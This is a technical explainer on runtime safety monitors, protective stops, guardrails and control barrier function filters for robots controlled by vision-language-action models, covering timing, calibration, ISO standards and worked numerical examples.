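# Runtime safety monitors for robots controlled by vision-language-action models

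## How these robots are controlled, and what a monitor can observe

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They then train it further on recordings of robots at work. The trained model that chooses the robot's actions is called its policy. Google's RT-2 established this approach in 2023. The monograph *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the development from RT-2 to the π models of the company Physical Intelligence. One of them, π0.5, works in homes that were not in its training data, and the newer π0.7 shows early signs of handling tasks that nobody demonstrated to it.

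A conventional industrial robot repeats a path that an engineer has checked, whereas a VLA uses billions of weights to compute a new path from camera images. Engineers cannot identify which of those weights would keep the arm away from a child's hand, so developers can run other processes alongside the policy. A runtime monitor watches the robot and can raise an alarm. A safety filter replaces or alters an unsafe action before the robot executes it. Some of these processes need only joint sensors, while others read the policy's internal values. What each can do depends on where it connects to the control loop.

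### One control cycle

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot with a wheeled base, a torso lift, four cameras and two six-jointed arms, each with a gripper. An encoder cuts each camera image into patches and turns every patch into a token, here a list of numbers that the network can process alongside words. The robot's joint positions and its instruction, such as "put the dishes in the sink", become tokens too. All the tokens pass through the layers of the backbone, the large network inherited from the vision-language model. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for every token, and these intermediate numbers are the policy's activations.

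The backbone generates a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate". This step runs less often than the others. A smaller network, the action expert, then takes input from the backbone and generates an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the policy outputs together. Each action is a list of 18 or 19 numbers that specify target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and target velocities for the base.

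*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the timing for π0.5 on a two-armed robot. A chunk holds 50 actions spaced 20 milliseconds apart, so it covers one second. Computing it takes 76 milliseconds, plus 10 to 20 for the trip over the local network to the computer that runs the model. The robot usually executes 25 of the 50 actions, then pauses while the policy computes a new chunk. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) calls the number of executed actions the execution horizon, and notes that a longer one gives smoother motion but slower reactions.

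During that half-second, no new camera image affects the plan. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes the policy as blind for the executed part of each chunk. A person's hand moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres in that time. Black, Galliker and Levine remove the pause by computing the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. Their method holds fixed the actions that will run during the computation and generates the rest to fit them. The robot moves more smoothly, but every action is still based on an image taken before its chunk began.

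Within a chunk, only the low-level controllers react. In π0.5 these are simple proportional-derivative controllers, and Black, Brown and colleagues add no trajectory planning or collision detection. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Physical AI*, write the law for such a controller as

u = K(q_target − q) + B(v_target − v) + f

where u is the torque on a joint, q its measured angle, v its measured velocity, K the stiffness, B the damping, and f a correction for loads such as gravity. Nothing in the formula depends on why the joint is short of its target. If the robot's arm meets a person's arm on the way to the plate, the targets move on, the gap grows, and the torque grows with it. With an illustrative stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian, a joint stuck 0.1 radians behind its target pushes with 20 newton-metres, or 40 newtons at half a metre from the joint. Gao and colleagues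 warn that stiff position control can produce excessive forces, especially where contact develops faster than the policy updates.

### Discrete tokens and continuous chunks

π0.5 generates its chunk as continuous numbers. Other policies write actions the way a language model writes words. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open policy with 7 billion parameters that takes one image and an instruction and outputs an action of seven numbers. Its designers divided the range of each number into 256 bins and gave each bin a token, overwriting the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary. The policy emits its tokens one after another and runs at about 6 Hz on a single RTX 4090 graphics card.

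This scheme needs many tokens for long chunks. One second of two-armed shirt folding, with 14 numbers 50 times a second, takes 700 tokens. *FAST* (2025) first compresses the chunk with the cosine transform used in JPEG images, which reduces the average to 53 tokens.

Diffusion and flow-matching policies start instead from a chunk of random noise. At each step, the network computes the direction in which to shift all the numbers at once, and after a few steps (10 in the original π0.5) the noise has become a usable motion. *FASTer* (2025) reports timings on one RTX 5090. For single-arm tasks in simulation, the flow policy π0 took 176 milliseconds per chunk, and its token-based version, π0-FAST, took between 197 and 556. For a robot with 21 degrees of freedom, π0 took about 230 milliseconds and π0-FAST about 1,100–3,000. The paper's own token policy, which emits several tokens per pass, was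 faster than both on the single-arm tasks, at 112 milliseconds.

A model can also combine the two approaches. π0.5 learns from FAST tokens in its first training stage but uses flow matching to generate actions when it runs. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) modifies OpenVLA to output a continuous action chunk in a single pass. According to the Shanghai monograph, most current generalist VLAs use continuous generation.

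A token policy assigns a probability to every possible token before it picks one, so a monitor can measure how widely the probabilities spread, and a filter can remove tokens before the choice. A flow policy doesn't list its possible outputs with probabilities, so a monitor has to generate several chunks from different noise and compare them to see how consistent the output is.

Token-based and diffusion policies can also move differently when they fail. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) ran one smaller policy of each type, neither built on a vision-language model, on the same simulated pushing task. The token-based policy failed with jerky, oscillating motion, while the diffusion policy moved smoothly but stalled. An alarm tuned to jerk would miss those stalls.

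### Three kinds of knowledge about dynamics

Predicting whether a motion will hurt someone requires knowledge of dynamics, or how a situation changes in response to an action. Complaints that VLAs are "opaque" can easily conflate three different things.

The robot's kinematics are usually known. The manufacturer supplies link lengths and joint limits, encoders measure the joint angles, and the position of every link follows from geometry. Given an action chunk, a program with no access to the policy can compute where the elbow should be at each of the next 50 steps.

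How objects, contacts and people will respond is mostly unknown. Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact state uncertain. A gripper can also be closed without holding an object securely. Touch provides some of the missing information, since a small push reveals how an object responds to force, but no known equations predict how a person will move, such as a toddler walking toward the table.

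A monitor might also draw on what the policy has learned about the consequences of its actions. π0.5 is trained to reproduce demonstrated actions and produce correct text, and its published objective has no term for predicting the next image or contact force. The network may have learned to anticipate these anyway, since good actions depend on such expectations. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have decoded gripper positions, object states and task phases from VLA activations using probes, which are small models trained to read a particular quantity. But a probe may read a quantity that the policy doesn't use. World-action models are a partial exception because they output predicted observations along with actions.

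"Opaque" describes the policy's learned expectations. Engineers can still measure the arm's geometry to the millimetre, and a filter can use those measurements without examining the policy's internals. Even a perfect readout of the policy's expectations about a wet glass would not establish how the glass will behave.

The term "black box" can be confusing because control theorists use it for the physical system. Lidard and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety with Agency* that conventional filters built on control barrier functions (CBFs, functions that limit how fast a system may approach danger) need a dynamics model to construct the function, check actions at run time, or both. They instead learned a filter by interacting with a racing simulator whose equations they treated as unavailable. A black-box filter for a VLA treats the policy as the black box and may well need a detailed model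 of the robot.

### Monitors, filters and shields

A monitor's alarm has no effect on the robot unless something acts on it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that carries out the override. The fallback deserves as much care as the monitor. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) warns that a naively executed fallback can create additional hazards. In its example, zero control input is a safe recovery for an aircraft at rest on the ground but not for one in the air. A robot arm holding a pan of hot oil poses a similar problem. A filter can also work without any alarm, for instance by clipping every joint command to a speed limit.

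A shield is a safety filter derived from a logical specification, such as "never carry the knife over an occupied chair, and eventually put it in the drawer". *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) constructs a similar filter, which computes whether the specification can still be satisfied after the proposed action and intervenes only when it cannot. The guarantee holds for any task policy, as long as the filter's model of the system is correct.

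Bhardwaj and colleagues classify monitors by whether they read the policy's inputs, internal features or outputs. If a policy predicts future observations, a monitor can also read those predictions. The signal a monitor reads determines how recent its information is. When π0.5 runs in the usual stop-and-go fashion, it produces new activations and a new action chunk about every 0.6 seconds, while joint sensors deliver many readings in that time.

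| Tap | What a monitor reads | When it changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Images, joint angles, motor currents, forces | With each sensor reading | Sensors only |
| Actions | Targets for up to a second ahead | Once per chunk | The policy's output |
| Activations | Numbers from the network's layers | Once per chunk | The inside of the network |
| Predicted futures | Predicted images or compressed states | Once per prediction | A policy that produces them |

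An action chunk contains the robot's next several planned movements, so a monitor that has the arm's geometry can check the whole chunk for collisions with the table or the wall before the robot moves. The check assumes that everything else in the room stays still and that the low-level controllers follow the plan.

### Task failure and physical harm

Bhardwaj and colleagues, following earlier work on robot monitoring, count a run as failed if the policy does not reach a success state within a time limit. A run therefore counts as a success even if the robot strikes someone's arm before placing the cup in time. If the robot runs out of time because it is waiting for a child to move, the run counts as a failure.

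The mismatch shows in their own monitor, which uses the activations to estimate how much of the task remains and raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the usual schedule. It does not penalize running ahead of schedule. That is sensible for catching a fumbled grasp, but the monitor could miss a robot rushing toward a person, because that robot may be on schedule throughout. Task failure and harm do overlap. Several of the team's real-robot tasks forbid spilling the contents of a bag or pushing a spoon off a plate, and a robot that drops a knife has both failed and created a hazard.

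A policy can also fail its task while its actions look physically valid. Gupta found that this happened in 19 of 50 episodes of a simulated two-armed task. Counting speed-limit violations distinguished the policy's failures from its successes about as well as chance. This is a strong result about predicting task failure. Gupta presents it as a strong negative result about the most common safety mechanism for VLAs, but it does not weaken the case for speed limits as protection, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed whether or not the task succeeds.

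### Safe sets and forward invariance

Control theory has useful terms for describing harm. Wang and colleagues begin with a constraint set, the states the system must stay in, such as all those in which the arm touches nobody. All other states make up the failure set.

A monitor that checks only whether the robot is currently in the failure set will detect some failures too late to prevent them. For example, a gripper that moves toward a wall at 1 metre per second and can decelerate at most 5 metres per second squared needs v²/2a, or 10 centimetres, to stop. When it is 5 centimetres from the wall, it has not touched anything, but no command can prevent the collision.

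A safe set excludes such states. It lies inside the constraint set, and from each of its states some sequence of commands keeps the system in the safe set. For the gripper, it contains the states whose distance to the wall is at least v²/2a. A safe command exists in each of these states, but the policy may choose an unsafe one. Forward invariance is the stronger property that, under a given controller, every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it.

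A VLA alone has no such proof. A filter can supply one by checking whether a proposed command would take the system out of the set and, if so, substituting one that would not. By Nagumo's theorem, which Wang and colleagues use, it is enough to show that at every point on the set's edge some available command moves the system inward or along the edge, without examining every possible future.

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are accurate. If the brakes deliver 2.5 metres per second squared, the true stopping distance is 20 centimetres and the set is wrong. If the obstacle is a person instead of a wall, they can step forward and shrink the distance without any command from the robot. Wang and colleagues report that the choice of method depends largely on whether engineers have a closed-form model of the dynamics and on how many numbers they need to describe the state. Their running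 example, a car on a track, needs five, but there is no agreed list of numbers for describing a kitchen with a person in it.

### Alarm scores and thresholds

The evidence for monitors without such a proof is statistical. A typical monitor scores how suspicious the robot's behaviour is at each moment and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which the alarm goes off at any point. The detection time is the moment of the first alarm in a failed run.

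A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but later or missed detections, so researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on the threshold. If every failed run is paired with every successful run, AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the failed run has the higher score. For example, ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs, and if the failed run scores higher in 91 of them, the AUROC is 0.91. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

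A monitor can have a good AUROC and still detect failures late. In simulation, the monitor built by Bhardwaj and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.909 over whole episodes. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected 19% of the failures by halfway through the episode and 64% by the end. Their formula for mean detection time also excludes failures that the monitor never detects.

When failures are rare, a larger share of alarms are false. Half the runs in that test were failures, but suppose that only 1 run in 20 fails in operation. Then 1,000 runs would contain 50 failures, of which the monitor would catch 32, and 950 successes, of which about 48 would set off the alarm, so most alarms would be false. To prevent physical harm, the monitor must also raise the alarm before contact, and the time left may be shorter than the interval between two scores.

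Split conformal calibration sets the monitor's threshold from held-out data. Gupta splits the demonstration episodes 80/20, computes scores on the calibration part, and uses their (1−α)(1+1/n) quantile as the threshold, where α is the tolerated error rate and n is the number of calibration scores.

Suppose an engineer records 19 successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and accepts false alarms on 10% of successful runs. Since 0.9 × 20 is 18, the threshold is the 18th-smallest score. If the six highest scores are 0.50, 0.55, 0.57, 0.61, 0.64 and 0.90, the threshold is 0.64. If a new successful run resembles these 19, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked together. Only the top two places set off the alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%. This holds however the scores are distributed, but the engineer needs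 at least 9 runs for a 10% rate and 99 for 1%.

Using one score per run matters because calibrating single time steps to a 1% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm in about 95% of 300-step runs, if the steps were independent. The bound covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never detected a collision could satisfy it.

Distribution shift, a difference between operating data and calibration data, breaks the assumption that a new run resembles the calibration runs. If dimmer lighting in a new kitchen raised every score by 0.1, five of the 19 calibration runs would have crossed 0.64, a false-alarm rate of 26%. A shift that lowers the scores of dangerous runs is worse, because it produces no burst of alarms to reveal it. Calibrating on demonstrations, as Gupta does, may introduce a shift from the start, since the policy's own runs can differ from the demonstrations. Black,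 Brown and colleagues designed π0.5 for homes it was not trained in, and a threshold calibrated in the laboratory carries no guarantee in such a home unless the robot's runs there resemble the calibration runs.

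## A protective stop that needs no access to the policy

An industrial arm can stop for an approaching person without any learned threshold. A laser scanner measures the distance to the person, and a safety controller halts the arm when that distance falls below a calculated minimum. The stop command bypasses the policy, so a VLA could replace the arm's usual program without changing the method. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out this method, called speed and separation monitoring, in its 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066. ISO 10218-2 (2025), the second part of *Robotics — Safety requirements*, now incorporates most of that specification and has a binding annex on the separation distance.

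*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical setup. The scanner monitors a protective field around the robot and a wider warning field around that. The arm runs at full speed while the warning field is clear. As a person crosses the warning field, the arm's speed falls in proportion to their remaining distance from the protective field, reaching zero at its edge.

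### The protective separation distance

The minimum distance is a sum of six terms, which *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) applies to a small industrial arm:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person can move before the arm is still: their speed times the sum of the reaction time and the stopping time.
- S_r is how far the robot travels during the reaction time, before braking begins.
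- S_s is how far it travels while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, or how far a hand can reach into the field before the sensor registers it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop. The person covers 0.64 metres in that time. If the arm is moving toward them at 1 metre per second and brakes evenly, it travels 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. With 0.20 metres for intrusion and 0.06 for the two measurement errors, the required separation is 1.15 metres. If the arm moves at half that speed with the same brakes, it stops in 0.15 seconds and the required separation falls to about 0.75 metres. Slowing down in the warning field therefore lets people come closer before the arm has to stop.

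Another standard, ISO 13855, sets the assumed approach speed at 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes 0.8 because its workspace is small. Compared with the walking speed, this halves the distance allowed for the person's movement, but anyone who moves faster than 0.8 metres per second could reach the robot arm before it stops.

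None of the six terms depends on the policy's goal. The policy does affect braking through the arm's speed, pose and load, but engineers can limit these and measure the worst case. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition adds safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance. The calculation fails if its physical inputs are wrong, for example because the brakes have worn or the gripper holds a heavier load than anyone tested.

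The policy would respond to a person more slowly than a protective stop would. With π0.5's stop-and-go timing, a person could walk about 1.1 metres before a new image affects the robot's motion, and the next action chunk might still not avoid them.

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) predicts the smallest gap between person and robot during braking and turns it into a control barrier function, the kind of filter the next section covers.

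### Handing control to a trusted fallback

The protective stop is a simple case of the Simplex architecture. Engineers first proposed Simplex for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The architecture combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one runs the system. In the robot cell, the VLA is the untrusted controller, the scanner and distance calculation form the monitor, and the braking system is the safe controller.

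The fallback controller doesn't have to be able to do the robot's task. For example, a controller that can only brake can protect people near a laundry-folding robot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry between the fallback and the main controller fundamental to Simplex. Auto GCAS, an aircraft system used as an example in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), responds to an imminent crash into the ground with a predefined roll and pull. The untrusted controller in such a design may be a neural network or a human pilot.

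Engineers usually verify the fallback in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation, which use no internal information about the main controller or the fallback. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of simulated F-16 aircraft occasionally issued unsafe commands. The architecture provably prevented collisions, although its checks still needed a model of the aircraft.

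Choosing the wrong fallback can injure someone. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception system had misclassified the situation, and the car pulled over instead of staying where it was.

### What a performance level demands

The stop must also work when someone needs it. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e, where e is the most demanding. The level depends on the hourly probability of a dangerous failure, which here means a fault that would prevent the stop. To estimate this probability, engineers consider how long each component lasts, how much redundancy the circuit has and what share of dangerous faults its self-checks detect. If the circuit has two redundant channels, they must also show that a single cause is unlikely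 to disable both.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens emergency stop made up of a stop button, a safety controller and two contactors, the switches that cut power to the motors. Together these parts have a dangerous failure rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in about 136 million hours, which qualifies for level e.

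According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition requires level d for most industrial robots. Level b is enough for robots with a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3 million hours, or some 340 years, without a failure.

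Switch manufacturers can avoid such a test because switches wear out in measurable ways, so they can run many samples to failure and calculate a failure rate. A neural network instead fails on particular inputs. A second copy with the same weights would fail on the same inputs, so duplicating the network adds no protection against these errors. Conformal calibration doesn't solve this problem either, because it bounds false alarms, whereas a performance level concerns missed stops.

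A VLA can still work in a cell with a level d stop, since the requirement applies to the scanner, the safety controller and the brakes. Difficulty arises when a learned component is part of the stop itself. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from January 2027, makes a similar distinction. It requires an outside body to assess machine-learning components that perform safety functions if their behaviour is fully or partially "self-evolving". It is debatable whether that term includes a network whose weights are fixed after training.

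### Hazards that distance leaves out

With a separation distance of a metre or more, someone working at the same table as the arm would keep it stopped most of the time. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones* proposes tracking workers with a camera, mapping where they spend their time, and redrawing the safety zones to save space and cycle time. This could prevent stops for people walking past, but not for someone who has to reach into the robot's workspace.

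Other tasks, such as handing someone a cup, require contact. ISO 10218 also allows power and force limiting, which permits contact but caps its force and pressure. As Hartmann and colleagues explain, the 2025 edition lists limits for different parts of the body, with separate values for brief impacts and for sustained pressure such as clamping. It also requires integrators, the companies that install robot cells, to measure the forces and pressures. But a force that is harmless from a padded gripper can cause a deep cut if the gripper is holding a knife.

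A robot's load can matter more to safety than the robot itself. ISO contrasts a small harmful payload, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. A scanner that measures only distance could not distinguish them. The standard does not cover the hazards of handling loads such as molten metal and acids. It also excludes household robots and places open to the public, so it does not apply to a π0.5 robot clearing dishes in someone's home. A separate ISO standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial service robots. Its new edition, a final draft awaiting approval, will replace the 2014 edition.

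### Robots that fall when the power is cut

A fixed arm can brake and stay still without power, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. They built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid, with a light curtain across the open side. When someone breaks the curtain, a safety controller sends a wireless command to the robot, and the robot's own balancing policy must then bring it to a standstill.

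An abrupt halt can cause a fall. If one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to complete the step before it can stand still. The fallback in this cell is therefore a proprietary policy running on a computer without a safety rating, and nobody has established its failure rate.

Ding and colleagues measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds and calculated a worst-case response of about 1.1 seconds for the whole system. A person could walk 1.76 metres in that time, not counting the robot's own movement. The calculation assumes a typical wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds, but the system tolerates up to 192 milliseconds. With the longer delay, the response takes almost 1.3 seconds and the person covers about 2 metres.

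In 12 trials that deliberately interrupted communication, the robot reached a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. This shows that the mechanism can work, but 12 successes are statistically compatible with a fall rate of up to 22%. Ding and colleagues also discuss a learned monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely and intervenes before a safe stop becomes impossible. The monitor could reduce falls, but its confidence score is not a substitute for a certified failure rate.

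A dedicated standard, ISO 25785-1, is still under development. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation on the project page for *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced, but only in industrial workplaces. A second part will cover how companies integrate them into applications. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard.

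### The case for modular guardrails

A protective stop cannot recognize a knife, and a language model that can may be too slow to prevent a collision. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude that robots need several specialized safety mechanisms outside the policy. They propose a guardrail with a decision gate that rejects inappropriate plans and an action gate that keeps each command within physical limits. Every command must pass through the guardrail before it reaches the motors. The guardrail should share no parameters or training objectives with the policy, and engineers should be able to test and replace each of its parts separately.

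One alternative is to train the policy itself to behave safely. Kim and colleagues accept that this improves typical behaviour, but if the policy fails in an unfamiliar situation, nothing stops its output from reaching the motors. They also consider a single external filter inadequate, because filters on actions miss hazards that depend on meaning, and filters on plans cannot guarantee that the robot will carry out an approved plan safely.

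Their main example is a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan in its gripper. In their design, the monitoring layer instead gives the action gate a larger keep-out zone around the child, such as 1.0 metre for a burn hazard rather than 0.3 metres for a collision. The robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away. If the action gate cannot maintain the distance, the decision gate rejects the plan or asks a person for help.

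Kim and colleagues present this as an architectural argument and do not test it in an experiment. The argument for an independent outer layer is convincing, since even a well-trained policy can fail and a scanner will not share its mistakes. It is less clear that such a layer can cover hazards like the knife. The strongest objection, which Kim and colleagues raise themselves, is that a guardrail that also relies on a foundation model may have learned from the same data as the policy. If both models mistake a knife for a spatula, the gate will approve the handover. Independence is therefore hardest to achieve for the hazards that a scanner misses. Kim and colleagues call for ways to measure how strongly the failures of two models are related, but do not provide one.

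Because they are concerned about shared failures, they also want the monitor to use explicit plans, trajectories and commands, and to avoid the policy's internal representations unless the policy is designed to expose them. A monitor that reads activations gains information about the policy but may also inherit its errors.

### A distance that depends on a verdict and its age

A design from August 2026 for the Niryo NED3 Pro, a small tabletop arm, uses some information about what an object is, as well as its distance. A camera tracks anything that enters the workspace, and a vision-language model counts the human hands in the image. The arm holds still if the model finds a hand; otherwise, it may take a detour close to the object. The model needs a fraction of a second to process each image, so a hand could enter after the camera captured the image used for the latest result.

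The design therefore converts each verdict into a score p between 0 for an object and 1 for a person. As the verdict ages, the score returns to a cautious default:

p(a) = p_default + (p_latest − p_default) · e^(−λa)

where a is the age of the verdict and λ sets how quickly it loses influence. The distance at which the arm holds back is the object's radius plus allowances for clearance, reaction time and classification errors, and a margin that grows with p. After an "object" verdict, the distance grows until the next verdict arrives. After a "person" verdict it shrinks toward the default, even if the person is still there. In one run it was 158 millimetres after a "person" verdict and 56 millimetres after a fresh "object" verdict.

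The developers compared this rule with two simpler ones while a box blocked the arm's path. One rule always treated the obstacle as a person, and the arm never moved while the box was there. The other relied on the latest verdict, and the arm completed all six runs, but in one its tool entered the detected outline of the box. With the age-dependent rule, the arm completed two of three runs and stayed clear of the box in all three.

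These runs are weak evidence for using the verdict's age. According to the logs, the intrusion happened because the tracker lost the box for four control steps, not because the verdict was outdated. In simulation, which provided a fairer comparison, the age-dependent rule was significantly safer than trusting the latest verdict when neither rule had an extra buffer, but the difference disappeared when both had the same extra buffer. The developers' proof of a minimum clearance would also require a buffer three to four times as large as the one they used. Their software treated an unreadable answer from the model as "no hands".

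Such errors are dangerous because this design lets the model reduce the separation distance. Conventional separation monitoring treats every intruder as a person, so mistaking a person for an object removes protection that a plain scanner would have provided. In the hot-pan example, the model can only increase a distance that already prevents collisions. If it fails to recognize that the pan is hot, the child is still protected from a collision but not from a burn.

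## A control barrier function placed after the policy

A control barrier function (CBF) lets a robot arm keep moving and limits only how fast it may approach an obstacle. A stop that treated every object like a person would keep the robot idle at a crowded table, because something is always within reach. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) places a CBF filter called AEGIS between a VLA and the robot. AEGIS needs the instruction, camera images and the policy's output, but nothing from inside the network, so developers can add it to a finished VLA without retraining.

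### From a camera image to two ellipsoids

The filter needs a distance, which an ordinary camera image does not supply. At the start of a task, AEGIS gives a vision-language model the image and the instruction, and prompts it to name exactly one object likely to obstruct the robot, such as a milk carton. The GroundingDINO detector finds the named object in the image, and AEGIS uses depth measurements from two sides to convert the pixels inside the detector's box into points in space. It then discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest remaining cluster, and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it.

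A second ellipsoid moves with the gripper and extends 6, 12 and 11 centimetres from its centre along its three axes. AEGIS measures the gap between the two ellipsoids with a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid. If the obstacle's ellipsoid lies entirely beyond the plane, the two cannot overlap, and h is the distance from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. A badly tilted plane always underestimates the gap, and the filter adjusts the tilt as the gripper moves.

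In the Niryo design, a vision-language model's answer changed how far the arm kept from an object. In AEGIS, the answer determines which object the filter protects, and the filter ignores everything else on the table. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) replaces the vision-language model's answer with the policy's own attention, which it uses to find the target and the obstacles.

### The barrier condition

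The safe set consists of all states x with h(x) ≥ 0. Nagumo's condition for staying inside it is that h does not decrease at the edge, where h = 0. A controller that enforced only this condition would not act until the gripper reached the edge, and would then have to stop it instantly. Forbidding h to decrease anywhere would be too strict, because a gripper that started 50 centimetres from a mug could never move closer to it.

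Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, adopted a condition between these extremes:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the obstacle, α(h) is large and h may fall quickly. As the gripper gets closer, h must fall more slowly, and at the edge, where h = 0, it may not decrease at all, which is Nagumo's condition. The function h is a CBF if, in every state, at least one available command satisfies the inequality.

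The proof of forward invariance is short when α(h) = γh for some positive constant γ. The condition then says that dh/dt + γh ≥ 0. Multiplying by e^(γt) turns the left side into the time derivative of h·e^(γt), so that product can never decrease. It follows that

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt)

A robot that starts with h(0) ≥ 0 therefore keeps h ≥ 0 at all later times, though it may keep getting closer to the edge. For other choices of α, the same argument works by comparing h with the solution of dy/dt = −α(y), which also never crosses zero.

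*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the technical conditions. The gradient of h must not vanish at the edge of the safe set, and the controller's output must not jump as the state changes. The paper also gives a converse, which states that if the safe set is closed and bounded and at least one controller can keep the system inside it, then h is a CBF on that set for some α. In principle, the CBF condition therefore doesn't rule out any such set that another method could protect.

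The condition also drives the robot back if it has left the set. Outside the set, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and the inequality forces h to rise. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under a continuing disturbance, the guarantee holds for a slightly larger set. For example, if γ is 10 per second and an unmodelled drift carries the gripper toward the obstacle at up to 2 centimetres per second, h can settle at −2 millimetres but no lower.

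### The smallest permitted correction

For many robots, the state changes according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. By the chain rule,

dh/dt = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u

The barrier condition is therefore a linear inequality in u. AEGIS searches the commands that satisfy it for the one that minimizes ‖u − u_VLA‖², the squared distance from the policy's command. Because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear, this is a quadratic program, and solvers handle small ones quickly. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the filter took 0.356 milliseconds per step on average, less than 2% of the control cycle.

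If the policy's command already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the solution lies on the boundary of the permitted commands. With the plane held fixed, the filter only removes the excess speed toward the obstacle. Suppose the policy commands speeds of 0.8 toward a bottle and 0.6 to the side, and the filter permits at most 0.5 toward the bottle. The robot then moves at 0.5 toward the bottle and 0.6 to the side, so it tends to slide around the bottle.

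A command aimed straight at the bottle has no sideways component for the filter to preserve. The filter slows the gripper to a stop in front of the bottle, and the robot stays there unless the policy's next commands lead around it. The filter only minimizes the correction at each moment, so it cannot determine which way around the bottle would complete the task.

Hu and colleagues locked the gripper's orientation in their experiments and modelled its motion as dp/dt = 0.2u, where p is the gripper's position in metres and u is the velocity command. The filter needs no values for mass, friction or torque, but it relies on the low-level controller to achieve the commanded velocity.

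### Two centimetres of warning

Hu and colleagues used α(h) = 10h and ran the control loop at 20 Hz. If the gripper moves straight toward the obstacle, dh/dt = −0.2u, and the condition becomes 0.2u ≤ 10h, or u ≤ 50h. A full-speed command of u = 1 therefore passes unchanged until h falls to 0.02 metres. At full speed the gripper moves 0.2 metres per second, or 1 centimetre in each 50-millisecond step, so the first correction comes two steps before contact would occur.

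From then on, each step covers half the remaining gap. The gripper is 2 centimetres from the edge, then 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and never reaches it. The fraction is the gain, 10, times the step length, 0.05 seconds. With a gain above 20, one step could carry the gripper past the edge, because the real filter acts only 20 times a second, while the proof assumes it acts continuously.

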